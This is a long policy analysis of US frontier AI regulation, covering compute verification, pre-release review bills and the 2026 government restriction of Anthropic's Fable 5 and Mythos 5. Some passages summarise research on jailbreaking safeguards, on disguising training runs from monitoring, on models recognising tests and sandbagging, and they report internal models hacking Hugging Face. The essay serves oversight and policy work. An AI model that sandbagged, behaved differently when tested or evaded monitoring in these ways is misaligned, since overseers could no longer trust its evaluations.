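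Redaction can remove the most useful part of a report. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions may well have been justified, but they leave the public to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it. That is tolerable if METR and at least one government official have seen that evidence.

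Confidential reports are also a target for theft. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials who need the information, but it would let every state attorney general opt in to receive incident reports. Foreign spies would then have dozens of offices to try to breach, some with weak security. The states could instead get prompt summaries and consult the technical details on a federal system.

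### Duplicate filings

From January 2027, a single incident may require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, each with different deadlines and forms. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. During an emergency, the engineers who understand the problem could spend their time helping lawyers prepare four reports instead of fixing it.

California, New York and Illinois each let an agency recognise a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. A developer that chooses the federal rule and breaks it also violates state law.

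No mandatory federal rule of this kind exists yet, so the provisions have no effect for now. Without waiting for Congress, the states could agree on a common form and accept a copy of the European report. Reports on the shared form would need to meet the shortest deadline, but a developer that can inform New York within 72 hours can send the same report to California. The cost of the paperwork is a weak argument against requiring reports from companies that spend billions of dollars on training, but it better supports letting them send their reports to a single address.

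### Developers assessing themselves

The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that developers assess themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects the state to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

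Defenders reply that developers know the technology best and that disclosure leaves them free to try different methods. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers rules based on demonstrated risks to approvals based on hypothetical harms. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

This defence was stronger when the law passed in 2025. Since then the risks have become concrete, and METR's work at both companies has shown that even a developer acting in good faith can overlook gaps in its own monitoring or understate its progress. Self-assessment still gives outside examiners a useful starting point, and they could not review a large company's safety work without it.

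Developers also assess for themselves whether they have to report at all, because each counts its own training compute and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires it to file the figure. A developer that says it stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to give the regulator a framework, a release report or notice of an incident.

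## Checking how much computing power was used

A regulator can test a developer's declared training compute by calculating it again from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. For 20,000 H100s that run for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation:

20,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

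At 65 per cent utilisation, the same chips would perform 10^26 operations in the same time, and American law would cover the model. An inspector can count chips and check dates, but utilisation is harder to check because it depends on how well the developer's software keeps the chips busy.

Large training runs rarely get near 65 per cent utilisation, so a regulator could accept a declaration of 6 × 10^25 here with little further checking. If the run had lasted 130 days, however, the total would be 8.9 × 10^25 at 40 per cent utilisation and 10^26 at 45 per cent, so whether the developer had to comply would depend on a difference of five percentage points.

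The result also depends on numerical precision. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so at 8 bits the same chips would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at about a third of peak speed. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of this size needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The formula gives only about 38,000 with the 16-bit speed used above, so they probably assumed a slower chip or left a margin. A regulator should require developers to state the precision and peak speed behind their figures.

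Chips also repeat work, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The developer may be honest, because the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token counts each operation once, while a counter on the chip includes the repeats. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two operations to the six. In the 130-day run at 40 per cent, that would raise the total from 8.9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. The American laws don't settle whether repeated operations count towards the total.

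### Evidence for each number

Billing records are the best evidence of how many chips a cloud customer had and for how long. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies charge for chips by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months, and a customer can hardly alter the records. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed gives the most computing the customer could have done. For example, a customer that rented 20,000 H100s for less than 58 days cannot have performed 10^26 operations on them at 16-bit precision.

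Scheduling software assigns jobs to chips, and its logs can show whether a customer ran one long job or hundreds of short ones. But these logs may omit details that a regulator needs. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* describes a university research cluster whose scheduler records that a job used a graphics processor but not which model. An A100 runs at less than a third of an H100's speed, so an hour on an unidentified chip could mean very different amounts of computing.

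Investigators can check both kinds of record against electricity use. The 20,000 chips in the example would draw up to 25.5 megawatts, excluding cooling, and use about 55,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. If the developer falsely claimed that half of them had been switched off, its electricity use would be far higher than the claim implied. Power is less useful for estimating utilisation, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Investigators would have to measure how power varies with work for each type of chip.

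The network's layout indicates which chips could have worked on the same model, and the traffic between machines narrows these down to the ones that probably did. Counters on the chips give the most direct evidence of utilisation, because they record how busy the arithmetic units are and how fast data moves to and from memory. Some cloud companies already collect these readings.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies use such records to calculate each large customer's total operations and report them to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The company would add up the customer's jobs and compare the result with the hours it billed. If it could not measure utilisation, it would use a default value. That default should be high, perhaps 65 per cent, so that customers near a threshold have a reason to supply real measurements. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately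 effective and relatively invasive.

BIS's November rule on remote access avoids the problem of utilisation because it limits the capacity a data centre supplies to certain customers rather than the total operations those customers perform.

### Telling training from other work

A customer that used enough chip-hours to train a frontier model may have used them to answer users' questions instead. Heim and colleagues examined what a cloud company could learn without reading the customer's code or data. They interviewed six providers and found that many already collect technical readings to maintain their equipment and improve their service.

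| Information | Does the provider usually have it? | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Upper limit on total operations |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips worked together, and on what kind of job |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Sometimes | Measured utilisation and a better guess at the kind of job |
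| Code, training data and model design | No | Which model the customer trained, on what data and with which safety tests |

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular exchanges of data between the chips and little internet traffic. Earlier studies had identified types of AI work from measurements of this kind with about 95 per cent accuracy. But those studies mostly used workloads that the researchers had created themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to the government.

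Three studies from 2026 improve on this evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current supplied to one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for language models that were new to it.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings once a second that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine chip models and distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The physical signs of training are hard to remove because training needs roughly three times as much computation as just processing the same text.

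Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a whole building's supply would be enough to detect training. In a typical large training run, all the chips compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. However, the readings were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm.

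Developers can make these methods less accurate by disguising training. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing power. Frontier training takes weeks, so the regulator has many chances to detect it and the developer has to use the extra computing power throughout.

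False alarms are a bigger practical problem than they seem from the accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. If a regulator used it on 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were undeclared training runs, the software would probably flag all ten and wrongly flag about 30 others. An alarm therefore justifies asking the customer for an explanation, but not imposing a fine.

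### Accounting for all of a company's computing

Another approach is to have a company explain what all its chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this compute accounting. The auditor estimates the company's total computing, verifies the declared uses and checks how much remains unexplained. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to verify that the visible computing went to the claimed uses and that no computing is hidden elsewhere.

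A company with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it can account for 200 million, including idle time, 16 million are unexplained. At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours would allow about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold of 10^26. But four such quarters would leave 64 million hours unexplained, close to the roughly 70 million needed to reach the threshold. The auditor therefore has to carry unexplained hours forward from one report to the next.

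*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such audits. It proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of computing that companies spend on making models more capable, which requires a reliable measure of that share.

Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user. The log would also include the code and data for research jobs. When a model answers questions, the log would identify the model and record whether its answers were later used in training. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI software and human reviewers would then decide which jobs helped to make models more capable. In the proposal's invented example, research on capabilities accounts for 64 per cent of the computing, serving customers for 19 per cent and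 idle chips for 7 per cent.

The company would publish the division, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing each used. As with a check of 30 chips, if 5 per cent of the computing in that class really belonged to capabilities research, the sample would have a 79 per cent chance of including a mislabelled project. The auditor would still have to recognise it from its description.

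Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Achieving this would require auditing measures beyond the basic scheme, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. The 6 per cent is best treated as a target. No company has tested the full scheme, and in a post introducing it, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

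An error of that size would be acceptable for detecting a fall in capabilities research from two-thirds of a company's computing to a fifth, but much less reassuring for checking a single model. If the error is a share of total computing, a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could misreport what 30,000 of them did. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 9.2 × 10^25 operations, almost enough for a covered model.

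California may soon need such measurements. SB 27, a state bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research and development from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on this research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. With a cap of 20 per cent and a measurement error of six percentage points, a company that reported 19 per cent might be using 25 per cent.

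### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that owns its data centre controls the scheduling logs, the chips and the people who maintain them. Its internal computing division could keep the same records as a cloud provider, but the division would be reporting on its own company.

A regulator can get some evidence from outside the developer, including the chip seller's invoices and the electricity company's meter readings. Together these show roughly how many chips the developer has and how many are running, but not what it uses them for. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is enough to train three covered models, but it could instead use all of that computing power to run a busy chatbot service.

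The regulator could require the developer to send its logs to an auditor as the software writes them, so that nobody can secretly rewrite them before an inspection. It could also install its own power meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a tamper-resistant meter clamped around the building's input cable, which would not depend on the developer's equipment or honesty. Comparing the readings with the logs could reveal, for instance, that chips listed as idle were drawing full power.

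*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a more specific check that compares the current drawn by a chip with an earlier recording of the declared job. The check works only if the recording is genuine. An auditor should therefore make the recording while the developer runs the job under supervision, and make a new one whenever the software changes substantially.

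### Hardware-based verification in 2026

The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used come from the chip, but they pass through software that the data centre's owner controls, so the owner could replace them with readings from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari say reliable monitoring would need protected access to the counters, a secret key on the chip to sign the readings, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues likewise found that current chips offer few readings that an outsider can trust.

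Some of the technology needed for these checks already exists. The H100 includes a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can prove which software is running without revealing its data. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that a customer might use this to prove how much computing power a training run used, but that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial data centres.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out a more ambitious design in which secure hardware issues a receipt for every job. A developer could then prove that none of its jobs contributed to a training run above the threshold and that the receipts accounted for the data centre's full capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such designs as still at an early stage.

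Other researchers want to avoid changing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of machines, in a log the owner cannot tamper with, as evidence that no undeclared jobs ran there. An auditor could then repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a cryptographic system for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would not show what a company's other chips were doing, so an auditor would still need to account for all of the company's computing.

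Assessments of whether verification is ready differ because they assume different amounts of trust. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says the amount and allocation of computing can be verified now or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for a treaty are not ready to deploy. Both can be right, because a national regulator with subpoenas, inspectors and penalties for false records could begin auditing companies this year, while rival governments that don't trust each other's records would need the hardware that researchers are still developing.

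### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to protect this information. A scheduling log can reveal when a new model will be ready and how much a company spends on each line of research. Detailed measurements can reveal even more. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a power cable. A building's power meter reveals much less than a probe on each chip, so a regulator should begin with the meter.

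Most checks need only a few facts from the detailed records: total chip-hours, the largest connected group of chips, measured utilisation and any unexplained use. A cloud company could calculate these and keep the underlying data in case an investigator has a specific reason to inspect it. Heim and colleagues add that providers would have to tell customers in their terms of service what they collect and who can see it.

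*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a closed computer system for cases where neither side trusts the other. The system would examine the developer's records and release only an answer in an agreed format. For example, it might report that no run exceeded 10^26 operations without revealing the size of any run. Both sides would monitor the equipment and repeat calculations to catch errors. This would be excessive for a routine audit of an American company, but it could be useful if the records also contained military work or another country's secrets.

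### Many smaller workloads

All these checks are easiest when a developer trains one model in one long run. Frontier developers now do a growing amount of reinforcement learning, text generation for training and repeated fine-tuning. Suppose a developer improves a model in 40 separate jobs, each using 2,000 H100s for about 37 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Each job performs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, so none would look like a frontier training run. Together they reach 10^26, and all of them would count towards the model's total under laws that include later training.

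The auditor therefore needs to know which model version each job started from and which version it produced. Dean and Larsen's log would help because, unlike a billing record, it links each research job to the jobs it started and marks answers that the company later used for training.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognise. The model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use, and other chips may adjust its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators may soon be unable to rely on the distinction between training and inference. Kimpson and colleagues' power method detects training in which the chips work in step, so it is less useful here.

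Some researchers would simplify the task by allowing monitored data centres to run only approved, finished models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that this rule is probably easier to check than a limit on the number of operations used in training, but cautions against relying on it alone. A domestic regulator that permits training has to check that training stays below the limit.

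Training thresholds don't count the computing power used after a model's release, and the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that growth in this use could undermine them. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring the energy used for individual answers relies on the same basic readings as monitoring a data centre's power. A regulator that already audits a company's total chip-hours could therefore extend its rules to large-scale use of finished models without building a second monitoring system.

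## Reviewing a model before release

A regulator can use reports and computing records to learn which models exist and how large they are. In a pre-deployment review, the regulator examines a finished model before users get it, and may be able to stop the release. No American statute requires such a review. The 2024 Senate bill set out a complete procedure for one, but the government had no such procedure when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

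### The evaluation in the 2024 Senate bill

The bill would have given the new office a year to design an evaluation with other agencies, according to its official text on GovInfo. The evaluation would have had to measure whether a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk above a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create such a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

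Researchers can measure this with an uplift trial. Two groups attempt the same task, such as planning a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model. Suppose that 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The uplift is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points, and its 95 per cent margin of error is:

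1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.16, or 16 points

The true uplift could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 31 points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin of error falls to 7 points, which is small enough to show a real effect. Recruiting 400 suitable people is slow and expensive, so testers often use automated questions instead. These are quicker but reveal less about what a person could do with the answers.

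The bill did not specify whose ability to measure. A model might greatly help a biology student but give an experienced virologist no help at all. The baseline also excluded every covered model, including those already on sale, so a new model that only matched its competitors could still exceed it. This would have prevented developers from justifying each dangerous model by pointing to the last one, but it could also have held back a model that added no new danger. Models below the compute threshold counted towards the baseline, which would have risen as they improved.

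The office would then have applied a standard rubric to decide whether the model had "sufficient safeguards". A model with dangerous knowledge could have passed if it reliably refused to share that knowledge.

The developer would have run the evaluation itself and sent the results with written notice of its plans. The Under Secretary would then have decided whether to open a review. The bill let the office demand "additional materials" but did not expressly give it the right to test the model. This is a serious weakness, because a developer that tests carelessly gets reassuring results. If the review found national security risks that were not sufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary could have prohibited the release, but would have had to explain why.

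### How long a dispute could last

Suppose that the bill had become law and the office accepted a developer's notice on 1 March 2027. If the developer contested a prohibition at every stage without delay, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 90 days | 29 May |
| Notice of the result | 5 days | 3 June |
| Second review | 90 days | 31 August |
| Notice of the second result | 5 days | 5 September |
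| Appeal to the Commerce Secretary | 90 days | 4 December |

The whole dispute would take about nine months. A developer that appealed immediately, without asking for a second review, would have an answer by 1 September. The first 90 days would begin only when the office accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for acceptance, so the dispute could have lasted much longer if the office was understaffed.

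However, the bill did not expressly require the developer to wait after giving notice. It banned releasing a model only if the Under Secretary had already prohibited its release. A developer could apparently have sent its notice and released the model the next day. The Commerce Secretary could have closed this gap by regulation, for instance by requiring notice 90 days before release, but the bill did not oblige the Secretary to do so.

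A late prohibition would still have had some effect on a model that stays on the developer's servers. The definition of "deploy" includes providing access, so the developer would have had to switch the service off. A late prohibition would have achieved little if the model's weights were already on thousands of computers.

The bill also did not clearly give the office power to reopen a case. If somebody found a way around a model's safeguards a year after release, the office would have needed another law to act. Congress could have fixed both problems by requiring developers to wait for a decision, with automatic permission to release if the office missed its deadline, and by allowing a new review when important evidence appeared.

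### Emergency orders and access for the National Security Agency

The FRONTIER Act does not provide for review before release. Instead, the text on Representative Trahan's website lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model at any time if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An order can cover development and internal use as well as release.

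The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. The Secretary must normally notify the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that the evidence supports it.

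A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. Courts can review a final order, but they can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that a developer trains largely on the original model's answers. This prevents a company from avoiding an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. The order does not bind someone who has already downloaded the weights and acts independently of the company.

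The definition covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a competitor's public model already gives the same help. Another clause suggests this argument would fail, because it excludes information available elsewhere only if the source is not a foundation model. The sponsors should settle this in the definition, because comparisons with rival models will probably arise in every case.

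In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a different approach in the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S. 5061. The bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). It covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health. A federal board would write the tests.

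The developer would have to supply the weights and the software needed to run the model. The agency could then train the model further to remove its refusals and measure what it can do without them. But the agency could only offer guidance. The developer would need no approval and could release the model on day 22, even if the tests were unfinished. The bill also has no procedure for disputed results. The government would learn of dangers but gain no new means of stopping them, so the bill would work best alongside the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

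Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill is stricter. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing programme.

### The restriction of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got past them would usually expose only harmless behaviour.

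According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked for weeks before the model's release with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and private groups to attack Fable's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

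The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. It threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

#### The two accounts

The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, denying foreigners access to Fable deprived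 them of very little.

The administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

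In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked who had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI might have changed its mind, or the department might have given more weight to the model's underlying abilities than to its safeguards. The letter contained no reasoning that would explain the discrepancy.

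Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. They can review an ordinary licence application, but this type of letter does not require it. The department therefore consulted less widely before cutting off a model with hundreds of millions of users than it might before approving a single shipment of chips.

#### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later, after reviewing the security concerns, the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its removal.

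Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, technical staff to help with the testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

#### What a statute would have changed

The episode shows that the government can act quickly without a review law. It restricted the model within three days of the release and obtained a technical fix within three weeks. That speed would have been valuable if the danger had been as serious as officials feared.

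The drawbacks were large, however. Export law let the department regulate foreigners' access, so it could not limit one risky function and leave the rest of the service running for everybody. Organisations that used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems also lost access. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no hearing. House members questioned the new use of export powers in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

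Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to describe the danger and to reveal the evidence at a hearing. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Secretary would have found it hard to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the act might not have brought Fable back sooner, because a provisional order can last more than twice as long as the June restriction, and a court could not have reviewed the evidence in that time.

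The 2024 Senate bill would have dealt with the safeguards before release, but tests by two governments had already failed to prevent the dispute. What was missing was an agreed way to judge how serious a newly found jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. A technique that only reproduces what older models can do would score low on the first measure. The government should write or at least approve the final scale, because the companies drafting it sell the models whose jailbreaks would be scored.

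### The White House's voluntary framework

Trump's order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models the review covers. A developer could ask whether a model it was still building would be covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access would come after the government's.

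An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, as the 2024 Senate bill did, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

On 3 August the White House declared its voluntary AI testing framework final without publishing it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House also withheld the test measures and the starting date. The next day, officials showed the framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that the framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and that no single official is in charge of it.

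The text was still secret as of mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. One of those open questions is whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments. If not, the UK AI Security Institute would lose early access to American models, and developers would lose some of their most experienced outside testers.

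Companies have reason to doubt that the framework is truly voluntary. Kessler warned the House committee that BIS could restrict the models of developers that ignored the order's process, S&P Global reports. During OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, officials approved individual customers, according to Yicai, and OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. In late September six companies signed the White House's agreement on controls and audits, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That agreement did not replace the unpublished terms for reviewing releases.

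| Scheme | When the government gets involved | Power to stop a release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | After the developer sends notice and test results; 90 days to review | Yes, after a review | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | At any time, if the risk is imminent | Yes, for 45 days, then 90 at a time | Covered |
| Secure AI Act | At least 21 days before release | No | Not clearly covered |
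| White House framework | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | None under the order | Only if the developer volunteers the model |

### What government testers can find

Government testers have repeatedly found problems that developers missed or accepted. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In most cases, the American testers got past its built-in safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

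The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. A rule that only jailbreak-proof models may be released would therefore stop every release. But the report also showed that jailbreaking had become much harder. Expert testers needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. A rubric should therefore measure how much time, skill and money an attack requires.

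Some doubt remains even when every test attack fails. If *n* independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be almost one in 1,000. A public model receives millions of requests, and attackers share the methods that work, so a few successes can spread quickly. Government testing before release works best when the developer also monitors use afterwards and the regulator can reopen its decision.

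#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily cheat on it, but its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well later.

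A model being tested for dangerous skills may deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, one team trained models to sandbag, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably from their answers. Further training on a single correct example restored the models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been.

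This result favours giving testers the weights, as Warner's bill would, or at least the ability to train the model further. A regulator that wants to know a model's maximum ability can treat the highest score under any method as its real level, without having to prove sandbagging. Problems with tests of a model's intentions, such as whether it would escape its developer's control, are harder to fix. Testers can make the setting more realistic or examine the model's internal calculations, but neither method can yet guarantee that a model will behave the same way outside the test.

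### Release cycles of weeks

Developers now update their models so often that a 90-day review could cover a model that its developer has already replaced. Suppose five developers each release a new version every six weeks. The office would receive about 43 notices a year, and if each review took the full 90 days, it would have this many open at once:

43 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 11

At 21 days each, it would have two or three. Delay also has a strategic drawback. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trails closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. If that is right, a 90-day review would use up about half of that lead.

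These are good arguments against reviewing every version, but not against reviewing the few that bring new dangers. Anthropic's promise of early access covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. A law could use a similar test and let developers release small updates after giving notice. Testers could also start on an unfinished version, as the order of 2 June allows, and repeat only the most important tests on the final one. Thirty days should be enough if testers have already had access for some weeks. Developers could reduce any delay by giving access earlier.

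### Internal use and open weights

Review before release comes too late for a model that causes harm while it is still in internal use. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing, so the review in the 2024 Senate bill would not have prevented the attack. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to such a model only if the Secretary learned of the danger in time. A better safeguard would be a short review before a developer gives a highly capable model broad access to its own systems. This review could focus on security and monitoring, since the company's staff are less likely than the public to want help with a biological weapon.

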